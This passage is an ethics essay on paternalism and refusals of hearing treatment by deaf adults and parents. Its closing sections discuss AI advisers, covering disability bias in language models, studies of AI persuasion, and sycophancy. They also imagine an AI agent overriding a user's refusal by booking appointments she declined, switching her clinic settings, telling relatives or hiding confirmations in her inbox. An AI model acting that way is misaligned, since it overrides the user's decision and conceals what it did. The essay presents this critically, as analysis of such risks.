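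David Enoch replies that the wrong lies in acting on the belief. If the evidence shows that someone will choose badly, other people don't wrong her by believing it, but her autonomy gives them a reason not to let that belief guide what they do to her. Groll makes a similar point about how a doctor should treat a refusal. Suppose a surgeon tells Ruth that he thought about overruling her, but that her distress would have outweighed the benefit. His decision is right, but she could still resent how he reached it, because he treated her refusal as one consideration among others when it should have settled the matter.

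This version of the view seems better than Shiffrin's because it lets an adviser be honest about what he thinks. But it assumes that a competent person's will has special authority, which not everyone accepts.

### Conly's case for coercion

In *Against Autonomy*, Conly (2013) argues that autonomy isn't valuable enough to justify what people lose by it. She wants governments to ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, and require people to save more and limit their debts. She takes research in psychology and behavioural economics to show that people reason badly in predictable ways and so fail to reach their own goals. Education doesn't cure this. Everyone knows that smoking is dangerous, yet about a fifth of American adults smoked when she was writing, and she thinks most of them probably wished they didn't. Higher prices reduce smoking, but not by enough.

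Her main example is a man about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. If he won't believe a warning, she would grab his arm, and she thinks it would be cruel to stand back out of respect for his decision. She sees no natural boundary between this case and the smoker's, because being informed, being rational and acting voluntarily all come in degrees. She would therefore decide each case by weighing the benefits of intervening against the drawbacks, including the psychological burden of coercion.

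Conly is right that the boundaries are blurred. But according to a review at libertarianism.org, *Against Paternalism*, individual rights are entirely missing from her book, and this distorts her idea of respect. If surgeons treated Ruth painlessly while she slept, and the benefit was somewhat larger than her distress on waking, most people would say that the surgeons had no right to touch her. Conly could add another harm, that nobody would feel safe in a hospital again. That may be true, but it would make other people's fear the main objection, when it is surely what the surgeons did to Ruth.

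Conly's conclusions are also narrower than her book's title suggests. She wants coercion to help people reach goals they already have, as with the many smokers who want to quit, but hearing isn't one of Ruth's goals. She also argues for laws made by elected governments in cases of obvious harm, and explicitly doesn't want individuals interfering in each other's lives. So even accepting her whole argument wouldn't justify overriding Ruth's refusal.

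### From informing to forcing

People can respond to a refusal in many ways besides accepting it or forcing treatment on the patient. The table lists six responses, in rough order of how much control they take from her.

| Response | What it might look like for Paula | What happens to her control |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Her audiologist tells her that the claim about balance is false | She decides as before, with one more fact |
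| Arguing | He explains why he thinks she should accept | She can reject his reasons, though he chose which to mention |
| Framing or nudging | He books her a consultation, which she can cancel by text message | Every option stays open, but he is relying on her inertia |
| Withholding | He doesn't mention that dizziness is a common side effect | She decides without knowing what she is deciding about |
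| Pressing | Her mother threatens to stop helping with the rent | She can still refuse, at a cost that someone else has added |
| Forcing | A surgeon treats her without her consent | She has no say |

Informing the person is the easiest step to defend. Mill thought the law could require sellers to label poisons, because no buyer can wish not to know that what he bought is poisonous. Some patients ask not to hear details, and an audiologist can respect that, but Paula has never asked to be left with a false belief.

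Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that trying to persuade someone with reasons, which Shiffrin regards as the respectful alternative to paternalism, can itself be paternalistic. Tsai thinks this happens when the persuader distrusts the other person's ability to weigh reasons, shows this distrust, and intrudes on a decision that is hers. Suppose Ruth has just read her audiologist's letter and wants a week to think. That evening her brother sends her twelve reasons to accept, all true. He sent them because he doubted that she would think of them herself, and she can tell. He has also intruded on her decision by doing her thinking for her before she could start.

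*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) agrees that this sort of persuasion can be wrong, but argues that it is wrong because it goes against the person's will. The two explanations lead to different conclusions if Ruth asks her brother for the list. Tsai could still find her brother's low opinion of her insulting, but on the 2017 paper's view her brother does nothing wrong by sending what she asked for. That view is easier to act on, because her brother can ask Ruth whether she wants to hear his reasons, but may not be a good judge of his own motives.

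Saying nothing can be insulting too. In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley argues that people have a duty, though not an absolute one, not to let distrust stop them from trying to persuade others. Galley is writing about moral disagreements, but the argument also applies to refusals of enhancement. An audiologist who thinks Paula is wrong but keeps quiet because he assumes she couldn't follow his reasoning treats her with as much contempt as someone who lectures her.

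How much arguing is acceptable also depends on who is doing it. In *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, Tsai suggests that a shared history, mutual knowledge and trust can make interference acceptable from a friend or spouse when it would be wrong from a stranger. Ruth's husband could raise the subject three times over dinner and tell her she is being stubborn, but a clinic that contacted her three times to say so would be harassing her. Closeness doesn't justify all interference, though, and it can make an insult worse. Tsai notes that people resent distrust more from those they know than from a government.

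Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised nudging. A *nudge* changes how options are presented so that people predictably choose differently, without forbidding anything or significantly changing the financial incentives. More staff save for retirement when their employer enrols them in a pension plan automatically and lets them opt out. Patients are more willing to have an operation when they are told it has a 90% survival rate than when they are told it has a 10% death rate, although the two mean the same thing. Thaler and Sunstein argue that someone has to present the options in some way, so it may as well be a way that helps people.

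But an audiologist who has to frame the numbers somehow can give Paula both versions. Thaler and Sunstein also say that a nudge should move people towards their own goals. By that standard, a clinic could offer Paula an automatic appointment if she had said she wanted to look into the therapy and kept putting it off. It couldn't justify nudging Ruth towards surgery, because hearing isn't one of her goals. A nudge designed for the average person can also be bad for a minority. A default that suits most people with hearing loss, many of whom once heard well, could easily be wrong for someone deaf from birth.

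Withholding comes after nudging in the table because the person can't correct for what she doesn't know. Cholbi, in *Identity Threat*, would place some forms of it later still. He imagines Tina, who wants her younger sister Ursula to choose the more demanding of two universities. Tina could post Ursula's application to the easier one too late, exaggerate the nightlife near the harder one, or throw away every leaflet from the easier one so that Ursula never seriously considers it. Cholbi thinks posting the application late is the least objectionable, because it only stops Ursula from getting what she has chosen. He thinks throwing away the leaflets is the worst, because it interferes with her ability to recognise what is worth considering, which is much closer to who she is.

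This is surprising, because most people would probably be angriest about the lost application. Cholbi's ranking is still a useful warning about medical advice. A clinic that never mentions sign language to the parents of a deaf baby may influence them more than any argument could, even though it forbids nothing. But forcing treatment on someone is not a minor intrusion, because it does more than frustrate her choice. A surgeon who operates without consent also invades her body, usually permanently, whereas Tina only posts a letter late.

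Pressing someone to accept a treatment can come close to forcing them. Mill allowed people to avoid someone whose conduct they dislike, so Ruth's sister may visit less often if she finds the visits upsetting. But if she threatens to stay away unless Ruth has the therapy, she is using her absence as a penalty. Mill also said that a tax meant to make alcohol harder to get differs only in degree from a ban, since it is a ban for people who can't afford the new price. The same reasoning applies to Bonnie Poitras Tucker's suggestion that society owes less support to people who choose to stay deaf. Her argument is based on fairness, not paternalism, but if a government acted on it, a rich Deaf person would lose some money, while Paula might have no real choice left.

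### Does an adaptive preference justify interference?

Someone might accept all this about Ruth and still think Paula's refusal is open to challenge. They might argue that if her preference adapted to a lack of options, it isn't really hers, so it isn't voluntary and a soft paternalist may interfere with it.

Showing that a refusal is adaptive doesn't show that it isn't voluntary. A lack of options isn't on Feinberg's list, and a person can adapt to having few options while fully informed and thinking clearly. On Serena Olsaretti's definition, a choice isn't voluntary if someone makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. Paula's refusal might well not be voluntary in this sense, since she can't afford three weeks without pay. But that is a reason to give her more options, and forced treatment would remove one.

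Begon also worries that people who already distrust a group may set the threshold for voluntariness so that its members keep failing to meet it, and then use soft paternalism as a pretext for overruling voluntary choices. She warns in particular against dismissing marginalised people's preferences as "merely adaptive", which has happened repeatedly to Deaf people.

A soft paternalist can take these points seriously and still help Paula with the facts and the wages, since neither kind of help overrides her refusal. In Mill's example, soft paternalism also permits holding someone back briefly to check what he knows. With surgery, the safe course during such a check is nearly always not to operate, which is what Paula has asked for. Emergencies are the exception, but Paula's deafness at 34 is not an emergency.

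### The law for adults

The law in England and Wales is stricter than soft paternalism about when someone may override a refusal. Besides protecting unwise decisions, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires people to take all practicable steps to help an adult decide before they conclude that she can't. She lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand, retain, or use and weigh the relevant information, or to communicate her decision.

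Paula's refusal isn't fully voluntary on Feinberg's account, because she has a relevant fact wrong. Under the Act, she would still have capacity, since believing a convincing video is not a disturbance of the mind. If she lived in London, her doctors would have to tell her the truth about the therapy and then accept her answer. Doctors may check a patient's understanding because her decision is unwise, but they can't conclude from that alone that she hasn't understood.

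Arneson's complaint about lines also applies here, because two patients who reason almost equally well can fall on different sides of the line. For medical treatment, a line still seems better than Conly's case-by-case balancing, because a surgeon who could overrule any refusal that looked harmful enough would be most tempted to overrule the patients whose lives he understood least.

### Parents who refuse for a child

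Ruth's refusal has authority because it is her own. A baby has no opinion about surgery, so someone else has to decide. Mill excluded children from his principle, and courts order blood transfusions for children whose parents refuse them on religious grounds. Overruling the parents is not paternalism towards them, on Dworkin's definition, because the aim is to protect the child. Parents who want to defend a refusal for their child therefore need a different argument from Ruth's.

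In 2011, doctors described two young brothers who had been severely to profoundly deaf from birth. Their parents, who could hear and worked as sign language interpreters, chose to raise them in American Sign Language alone, without implants or hearing aids. Earlier disputes of this kind had mostly involved Deaf parents and had generally ended in the parents' favour. The doctors asked whether it should matter that these parents could hear, and whether someone should report them to child protection services. They concluded that such cases depend heavily on context.

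An American judge faced a similar question in 2002, when a mother named Larsen refused implants for her children. According to Bridges4Kids (2002), the judge had "no doubt" that implants would be in the children's best interest, but declined to order them. She said courts can intervene in parents' medical decisions only in an emergency, which this wasn't. She also gave weight to the mother's unwillingness to take part in the care the children would need after surgery.

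The ethicist Lynn Gillam's idea of a *zone of parental discretion* helps explain how a judge could think a refusal wrong for the children and still let it stand. Gillam thinks parents may make any decision that is good enough. If they always had to do what was best for their child, anyone could condemn them for picking the second-best school. To find out whether a refusal is good enough, one asks whether it would harm the child, then compares that harm with the harm of overruling the parents. Douglas Diekema also focuses on harm, and thinks the state should step in only if the harm is significant, serious, imminent and preventable.

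People who apply this test to implants usually argue that refusal falls inside the zone. A deaf child without an implant is likely to have fewer jobs and friends to choose from, but a loving family, a Deaf community and devices that turn speech into text can partly make up for that. Forcing the operation might do more damage, because an implant needs years of adjustment and speech therapy, and if the parents won't help, the child may end up with neither good speech nor fluent signing. Julian Savulescu, by contrast, has argued that failing to give a profoundly deaf child an implant amounts to neglect.

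The argument from aftercare is strong, but it gives parents more protection from a court order the less willing they are to cooperate, because an implant would then help their child less. This seems unfair to parents who would have made the best of the implant. But a court still has to consider what would actually happen to the child, and it can't make a mother enthusiastic about practising vowels every evening.

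Gene therapy may weaken the argument for letting parents refuse a cochlear implant for a deaf baby. A child who could hear well after the therapy would not need her parents to switch on a device each morning, and would pick up some speech from neighbours and other children. If the early results last, refusing the therapy for a baby will be harder to defend than refusing an implant is now.

### The child's open future

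The best-known argument for limiting parents' discretion comes from Feinberg's 1980 essay on the child's "right to an open future". He argued that parents should protect their children's right to make certain choices as adults, and that they violate this right if they close those choices off too early. For example, he argued that Amish parents shouldn't keep their children out of school, because this confines them to a life of manual labour.

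The argument favours implants for deaf children. Children who get them before about eighteen months learn to understand and produce speech better than those who get them later, and results are noticeably worse after age three. Parents who wait until their daughter can decide for herself will therefore have made most of the decision for her. If they choose the implant, she can still learn to sign, join the Deaf community or stop using the device.

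Critics reply that no upbringing keeps every option open. A child who spends her early years in speech therapy, among people who don't sign, may learn to sign at twenty, but she won't have grown up Deaf. Parents therefore have to decide which options matter most, which brings back the dispute about whether the hearing world offers better lives. For a baby with OTOF deafness, even choosing an implant first would rule out gene therapy in that ear.

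These replies show that we can't measure how open a child's future is by counting options. The options an implant offers may still be important, and missing early access to speech is unusually hard to make up for later. But the same reasoning supports giving the child a signed language, which is also much easier to learn early and needs no surgery.

### Why language can't wait

Language deprivation, the lack of early access to any language, is a more urgent danger to a deaf child than the lack of an implant. Gale and Martin (2026) stress in *Deaf children's early sign language access* that the resulting delays come from obstacles around the child, not from any inability in the child, and that well-organised early support can prevent these delays. Deaf children still arrive at kindergarten with them.

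The effects can last a lifetime. *Language and Cognitive Development in Bimodal Bilingual Deaf Children in Hearing Families* reports that deaf signers provide the strongest evidence for a critical period in language learning, because some of them had no accessible language until late in childhood. It also describes research on deaf children of hearing parents who were first exposed to American Sign Language at various ages up to three. Those exposed by six months had vocabularies as large as the control group's. *Ethics Rounds*, a discussion of whether all deaf children should learn to sign, reports that experts agree a child needs regular exposure to an accessible language before age five to become fully competent in any language.

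Specialists disagree about how far implants solve the problem. *An approach designed to fail deaf children and their parents* maintains that only a small minority of deaf children acquire spoken language naturally, with or without implants. *A Longitudinal Exploratory Case-Series Comparing Morphological Trajectories in Four Early-Implanted Greek-Cypriot Children* describes spoken language as highly effective for implanted children in hearing families, and cites a growing number of studies that favour operating early. The first claim looks too pessimistic for children who get implants today. But nobody can reliably predict which children will do badly, and by the time it is obvious, a child who has had no sign language may have lost several years of language learning.

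Timing also matters for children whose implants work well. American surgeons consider implants appropriate from about nine months, but the most successful signers had started by six months. A deaf baby waiting for an operation can see signs from her first day, so parents who plan on an implant have a reason to sign as well, even if they expect to need it for only a year or two. Most hearing parents don't sign, partly because learning a language with a new baby is hard work and partly because some professionals still advise against it.

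If the test is serious and preventable harm, parents most clearly exceed the zone of parental discretion when they refuse a child any language that the child can take in. A family that turned down an implant and also refused to sign would leave the child almost no language to learn from. The state would have good reason to step in, beginning with sign language classes and regular visits from Deaf adults, which are cheaper and far less intrusive than surgery.

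The two brothers were in no such danger. Their parents could sign to them fluently from birth, which very few hearing parents can do, and it is hard to see why the parents' ability to hear should count against them. Their refusal of hearing aids is harder to defend than their refusal of surgery, because a hearing aid carries no surgical risk and can be taken out. Hearing aids might have done little for boys so severely deaf, but the boys could have tried them and kept signing.

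## An AI that can only advise

Ruth's assistant can't operate on her or take away her choices. Like an audiologist, it can inform her, argue with her or choose how to present the numbers, and the same limits apply when it does. But it learned most of what it knows about deaf people from other people's writing, and it can produce arguments much faster than any audiologist.

### How far to trust its judgement

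A language model learns by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. Most of the people who wrote that text can hear, and non-disabled people tend to underestimate how satisfied disabled people are with their lives. A model that predicts well what people would write about a deaf woman's life will therefore tend to repeat the underestimate, even if none of its developers share it. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) reports that models often portray disabled people as lacking independence, and that some treat disability as a condition to be fixed.

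Researchers measured something close to this underestimate in *Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling* (2025). They had four models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2) complete a questionnaire 200 times each as someone living in the United States. None of the imaginary Americans had a disability. Their average life satisfaction ranged from 7.4 to 8.06 out of 10 across the models, while real Americans averaged 5.96. When the models were told to answer as a person with a disability, average satisfaction was lower in all four, and Gemma 3's fell from 7.4 to 4.3.

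Disabled people do report somewhat lower satisfaction on average, so some drop in the models' ratings would be accurate. But three points is a large drop. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of about two points, the drop of half a standard deviation that Richard Lucas found in Germany would be only one point. This comparison is rough, because Lucas studied people who became disabled, and nobody checked the models' answers against disabled people's own ratings. The imaginary disabled people also tended to be older, poorer and less educated, which might explain part of the three-point drop.

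Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025), in *AccessEval*, tested whether models answer practical questions differently when the question mentions a disability. They made nine further versions of each of 234 ordinary questions, one for each type of disability. One question asked how parents can support their children's education at home, and another version asked the same about children with vision impairments. They put all the questions to 21 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Software rated the tone of the answers, and another language model rated accuracy, relevance and completeness. When the question mentioned a hearing impairment, the tone was at least 5% worse than in the ordinary version in 67% of pairs, the highest share for any disability, and the quality was at least 5% worse in 42%. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, recommended Braille and screen readers for people who can't hear.

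These percentages show how many answers got worse, but not by how much. Even if mentioning deafness had no effect, random variation would make many answers score worse, perhaps nearly half. So the 67% is worrying, but the 42% is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers improved. The tone software relies on a list of positive and negative words, so an answer can score badly for using a word like "loss" without being disrespectful. Current models are far more capable and probably make fewer blunders about Braille. But the larger models in the test were more accurate without having a better tone, so greater ability may not have improved the tone of current models.

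A biased adviser may also fail to mention good options. *Generating Job Recommendations for People With Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorder* tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 by giving them the hospital discharge summaries of 450 patients and asking for suitable jobs. Both models kept suggesting routine, entry-level work. Even when told to vary its answers, Gemini chose "library assistant" for almost 48% of its 1,350 suggestions. An assistant that treated Paula this way might help her ask the hotel laundry for leave and never mention that she could look for a better job.

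Models can also make disabled lives sound too good. For *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) had three older models write social media posts as disabled people, including deaf people, and compared these with Reddit posts by real disabled people. The models' posts were more cheerful and often left out the hardship. People may post on Reddit mostly when things are going badly, which could explain some of the gap. But the researchers suspect that developers overcorrected when they trained models not to insult disabled people. Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It’s Not Always Accurate* (2026) describes a study that found both faults in AI-written stories, which presented people with intellectual disabilities as inspiring but expressed hesitation about including them. So the same assistant might underrate Ruth's life when it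 estimates her well-being and describe it too cheerfully when it writes to her.

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) reports a different error. People who feel free to run their own lives tend to be more satisfied with them, but all four models in the study gave this too little weight when predicting life satisfaction. An assistant with the same fault would be too optimistic about how Ruth would feel if her family wore her down until she agreed to surgery.

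None of these studies asked a model whether a particular Deaf adult would be better off hearing. Researchers could test this by describing Ruth's marriage, job, health and friends to a model, asking how satisfied she probably is, then adding that she is deaf and asking again. They could compare any fall in the model's estimate with what Deaf people in similar circumstances report.

Ruth can't easily run such a test herself, and a wrong answer from the assistant would look the same as a right one. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, point out that most tools give some sign when they fail. A broken shovel looks broken, and a radiologist can see when a patient hasn't held their breath during a scan. AI advice usually comes with no such warning, and it gets less reliable as a case becomes less like the training data. Ruth, a signing woman of 34 considering a therapy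 approved a few months ago, is a very unusual case, so her assistant should tell her that its estimate is based mostly on results from children.

### How persuasive it is

A poor judgement does less damage if nobody acts on it. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI can be very hard to resist. Its four experiments, with 6,923 people, compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something non-political, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points further. In the fourth, AI raised far more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did, although each person had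 at most £1 to give.

The advantage seems to come from volume. AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuasiveness rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. People could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. AI averaged roughly 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, and Ruth would be in the same position if her assistant sent her that many about hearing.

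An obvious safeguard is to make the assistant say only true things. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that models could talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at misleading people. This helps, but it isn't enough. The twelve reasons Ruth's brother sent her were all true, and an assistant could send her fifty true reasons that all favored the same choice.

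Much of the effect wears off. When Hackenburg's team contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them. The single conversation moved opinion by the equivalent of 21 percentage points, and the eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1. Because people outside a study don't have to sit through an openly persuasive conversation, the researchers conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the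 AI persuasion?*, also argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies hasn't appeared in the real world.

This is more reassuring about elections than about Ruth. A campaign has to find people who will discuss tax policy with a chatbot for 14 minutes, but Ruth brought up the therapy herself and wants to talk about it. Her situation is closer to the single conversation than to the eight weeks. Neither arm of the experiment tested a hidden slant in a conversation that the user started about a decision she is making.

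It might help if the assistant admitted that it was trying to change her mind. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that the AI intended to persuade them reduced its influence on all 60 British policy issues in the study. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), where AI argued against people's conspiracy beliefs, a similar warning made no detectable difference. Evidence did matter there, as an AI instructed to persuade without it did much worse. Perhaps people accept good evidence about a matter of fact even from someone with an agenda, but become warier when the question is partly about values. If so, a warning would suit both women, making Ruth more careful about the assistant's praise of music without stopping Paula from believing the trial results about balance.

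People are also less inclined to argue with a machine. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and the replies persuaded them more. Ruth's assistant could counteract this by asking for her best objection and telling her when the objection has changed its estimate.

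An AI can't entirely avoid influencing people by staying neutral. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, people's opinions shifted even when the AI wasn't instructed to push them in a particular direction.

### From political opinions to medical choices

A change of opinion about tax policy can fade without consequences. But if an enthusiastic conversation led Ruth to book the therapy for the following week, the therapy could affect her ears long after her enthusiasm had faded. The decay that Hackenburg and his colleagues found is therefore much less comforting when the choice is surgery.

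On the other hand, it is probably harder to persuade people to have an operation than to change their opinions. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), a randomised trial, offers some support for this. Compared with no message, a chatbot raised people's stated intention to take a stool test by about 13 points, but to have a colonoscopy, which is far more invasive, by only about 4. For colonoscopy, it did no better than written material from experts. The trial measured only stated intentions, and even fewer people may have followed through. Gene therapy also requires a surgeon's agreement, time off work and months of practice, all of which give people chances to reconsider.

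AI can also encourage refusals. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a healthcare experiment in which patients given access to a chatbot found communication with their doctors less smooth and said they were less likely to follow medical advice. It notes that this could spare them unnecessary treatment or lead them to decline useful treatment. An assistant that thinks Paula's refusal is a mistake should at least consider whether an earlier conversation with an AI contributed to it.

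Political experiments also leave out relationships. Hackenburg and his colleagues had strangers talk to strangers, and they warn that AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom people already know and trust. Ruth's husband may well have more influence on her than any chatbot. But an assistant that has helped her every day for two years isn't quite a stranger either, and no one has measured how much its opinion would count.

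### What the assistant is for

Two developers have published guidance on how their models should handle a disagreement with a user. Anthropic, in its January 2026 constitution for Claude, asks the model to care about people's long-term well-being and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only herself, Claude should generally lean towards her autonomy. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec allow a model to push back politely when a request conflicts with the user's interests, as reflected in her long-term goals, but tell it to respect her final decision. They also forbid the model to steer people to pursue an agenda of its own.

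Under either document, Ruth could refuse without interference. They differ a little on what would justify raising an objection. OpenAI's wording refers to the user's own goals, so it would justify objecting to Ruth's self-defeating plan to get implants in both ears while she waits for the therapy, but not to her lack of interest in sound. Anthropic's concern for well-being could justify objecting to more, although the company also warns Claude against being paternalistic or imposing its own idea of what is good for someone.

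In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI to do more to help people flourish. They accept that such systems could easily become paternalistic, particularly if they push everyone towards a hidden idea of the good life. They therefore distinguish "consented guidance", where a user authorises a system to help her live up to her higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", where someone else sets the goals. If Ruth told her assistant to nag her about exercise, its nagging would be consented guidance, but she has never asked it to nag her about her hearing.

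This distinction is sensible, but it depends on how specific the consent has to be. Suppose Ruth once ticked a box that said "help me thrive". A company could read almost anything into that, including a duty to keep mentioning surgery. The consent should cover the specific subject, and Ruth should be able to withdraw it with a single sentence.

Cass Sunstein, who helped to popularise nudging, is more hopeful about AI that steers people. He has proposed *choice engines*, AI systems that recommend options to people who lack information or whose biases lead them to harm their future selves. Someone buying a car may look at the price and ignore ten years of fuel bills. A choice engine could put the car with the lowest total cost at the top of the list and leave the others available. It can also adapt to individual differences, which partly answers the complaint that a nudge designed for the average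 person may be bad for a minority. A choice engine for Ruth would start from the fact that she signs and has been deaf from birth.

Sunstein acknowledges that whoever runs a choice engine might design it to exploit people, and that the AI might have biases of its own. The tests of disability bias give a concrete example of the second risk. Fuel bills are also an easy case, because almost everyone would rather pay less for the same journey. The engine can safely assume that goal, but it would have to ask Ruth whether she wants to hear. If she said no, it would have no reason to recommend the therapy unless it thought she was wrong about her own goals.

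Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, doubt that AI can simply serve the preferences people already have, because using AI changes what they want. They divide preferences into layers: passing wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments such as identity, and values. They argue that developers should control how AI influences all of these over time. Among other things, changes in a person's values should remain "epistemically grounded", roughly meaning that they should rest on good information, and the person should endorse them on reflection.

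On a natural reading, this lets a system correct a factual error behind a preference, even if the preference then changes. Paula's belief that the therapy ruins people's balance is a clear case. Ruth's view that her time is better spent on her pupils contains no factual error. A belief that the Deaf community would reject her if she could hear falls in between, and the assistant can honestly say only that nobody knows yet.

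The permission has to cover acceptances as well as refusals. If another Deaf woman were about to accept the therapy because she expected to be chatting on the phone within a month, the assistant should correct her just as readily. Kanwal and Tran also note that the way someone asks about a preference can change it, so the assistant should take some care in how it asks questions.

### What to tell Ruth and Paula

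Suppose the assistant thinks both women would probably benefit from the therapy. The table shows what it might do under four views of its job.

| View of its job | With Ruth | With Paula |
|---|---|---|
| Give facts only | Explains how little is known about adults, and that an implant rules out the therapy in that ear | Tells her the claim about balance is false and that dizziness is a common side effect |
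| Disagree once | Does the same, offers its own opinion, and then drops the subject | Does the same, helps her look for better options, and gives its opinion once if she wants it |
| Keep persuading | Returns every few weeks with new arguments about music and voices | Keeps arguing after she has the facts and the leave and has still said no |
| Please the user | Praises her decision and keeps its doubts to itself | Tells her she is right to be afraid |

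Giving only facts could do the least harm if the assistant's opinion may be biased and people find it hard to resist. But the assistant still has to choose which facts to mention, and a biased system will show some of its bias in that choice. If Ruth asked what it thinks and it refused to answer, she would have to guess, and she might reasonably suspect that it disagreed with her.

Disagreeing once seems better, provided the assistant offers its opinion without imposing it. It could tell Ruth: "The largest trial of this kind of therapy included only three adults, and two of them gained some hearing. I lean slightly towards trying it, but I learned about deafness mostly from hearing people, so I may be underrating the life you have. Would you like my reasons?" If she says no, it should stop. If she says yes, two or three reasons that she has time to question are better than thirty, and it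 should include the best reason against trying the therapy.

Writing that message might change the assistant's mind. Once it has allowed for the thin evidence on adults, the months of practice and its own likely bias, it may find that it hardly disagrees any more.

With Paula, the assistant should start with her false belief about balance, because her refusal partly depends on it. It should show her the source of the correct information and, if possible, give her that information in sign language, since the false claim reached her that way. But it shouldn't imply that the therapy has no side effects. Then it can ask what she would want if the wages, the travel and the fear were all dealt with together, which is one of the questions that helped to distinguish her refusal from Ruth's.

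The assistant can also help Paula get options she lacks. It could draft a request for paid leave for her to send to her manager if she wants to, and look for a Deaf adult who chose an implant and will talk about it. It should offer the same help with getting an interpreter or a better-paid job, because if it mentions only the options that lead to surgery, it is still persuading her.

If Paula still says no, the assistant may give its opinion once, provided she wants to hear it, and should then drop the subject. If she says she isn't sure, it has good reason to continue, because she is still deciding.

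A good friend might keep nagging Ruth if the therapy really would make her life much better, but an AI may have less licence to do so. Tsai's work on persuasion suggests that friends earn some of that licence through a shared history, and an assistant that remembers her appointments may not have earned it. The same AI model may also be talking to thousands of Deaf people, while Ruth's brother pesters only her. If the model underrates deaf lives, it will push all of them the same way, and they can't count on another adviser making the opposite mistake to offset it.

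Stopping doesn't have to be permanent. The assistant could ask Ruth whether she wants to hear about any new results researchers publish from more adults. If she says yes, it can raise the subject again without badgering her. Whatever she said before, it should speak up if she is about to book the implants that would defeat her plan, because she would presumably be angry if it kept quiet out of politeness.

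### The adviser that always agrees

An assistant designed to avoid nagging may end up avoiding disagreement altogether. Researchers call an AI's habit of telling users what they want to hear *sycophancy*, and Laukkonen and his colleagues list it among the faults a model can have while obeying every safety rule. A company may even profit from sycophancy if people prefer to return to an assistant that agrees with them.

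An assistant that never challenges a choice can mislead people while appearing to respect their autonomy. If it tells Paula that her fear is understandable but doesn't mention that the video was wrong, she will still base her decision on a falsehood. If it assures Ruth that being deaf is a gift and that she would gain nothing by hearing, it exaggerates, as the models in the Reddit study did, and she may find this as patronising as being told that she is broken.

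A sycophantic assistant would treat people who accept the therapy no better. If Ruth asked for it only because she had lost her job, the assistant would praise her courage without asking whether she would still want the therapy if she found a new job.

Anthropic's constitution rules out even white lies, which seems right for medical advice. The assistant needn't announce every doubt, and it can be gentle about the ones it mentions. But when Ruth asks whether it thinks she is making a mistake, she wants to learn something she can't get from her own conviction. If it would say no whatever it thought, she learns nothing from its answer, even when it sincerely agrees with her.

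## An AI that can act

Ruth lets her assistant manage her calendar, answer routine email and use the clinic's booking system to save time. The assistant still estimates that the gene therapy she declined would benefit her, and it can now act on that estimate as well as argue for it.

### Four ways to act against a refusal

The assistant could book a consultation that Ruth has said she doesn't want. It could change a default, for example by switching her clinic settings from "do not contact me about this treatment" to "keep me informed". It could write to her sister, who would certainly contact Ruth. A future surgical system might even carry out the procedure.

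| Action | Could Ruth reverse it? | Would she notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a consultation | Yes, by cancelling | Probably, when the confirmation arrives |
| Changing a default | Yes, in a few seconds | Perhaps never |
| Telling relatives | No, though she can ask them to drop the subject | Probably, but she may not learn who told them |
| Carrying out a procedure | No, or only in part | Yes, but too late to stop it |

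A default is easy to change back, but that doesn't help Ruth if she never finds out about it. Psychologists call people's tendency to push back when something restricts their freedom *reactance*. *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* suggests that AI may restrict people so unobtrusively that they never push back. A hidden default therefore seems worse than an open booking. Telling her sister is worse still, because it can't be undone, and surgery is by far the worst. An assistant that runs Ruth's inbox could also hide a booking by filing the confirmation where she won't look.

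Researchers have proposed sensible rules for such cases. *EEFA* (2026), a framework for judging AI agents, includes checks on whether an agent seeks confirmation, recognises irreversible actions and acts in proportion. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) recommends requiring confirmation for high-impact actions and letting users pause or reverse what an agent does.

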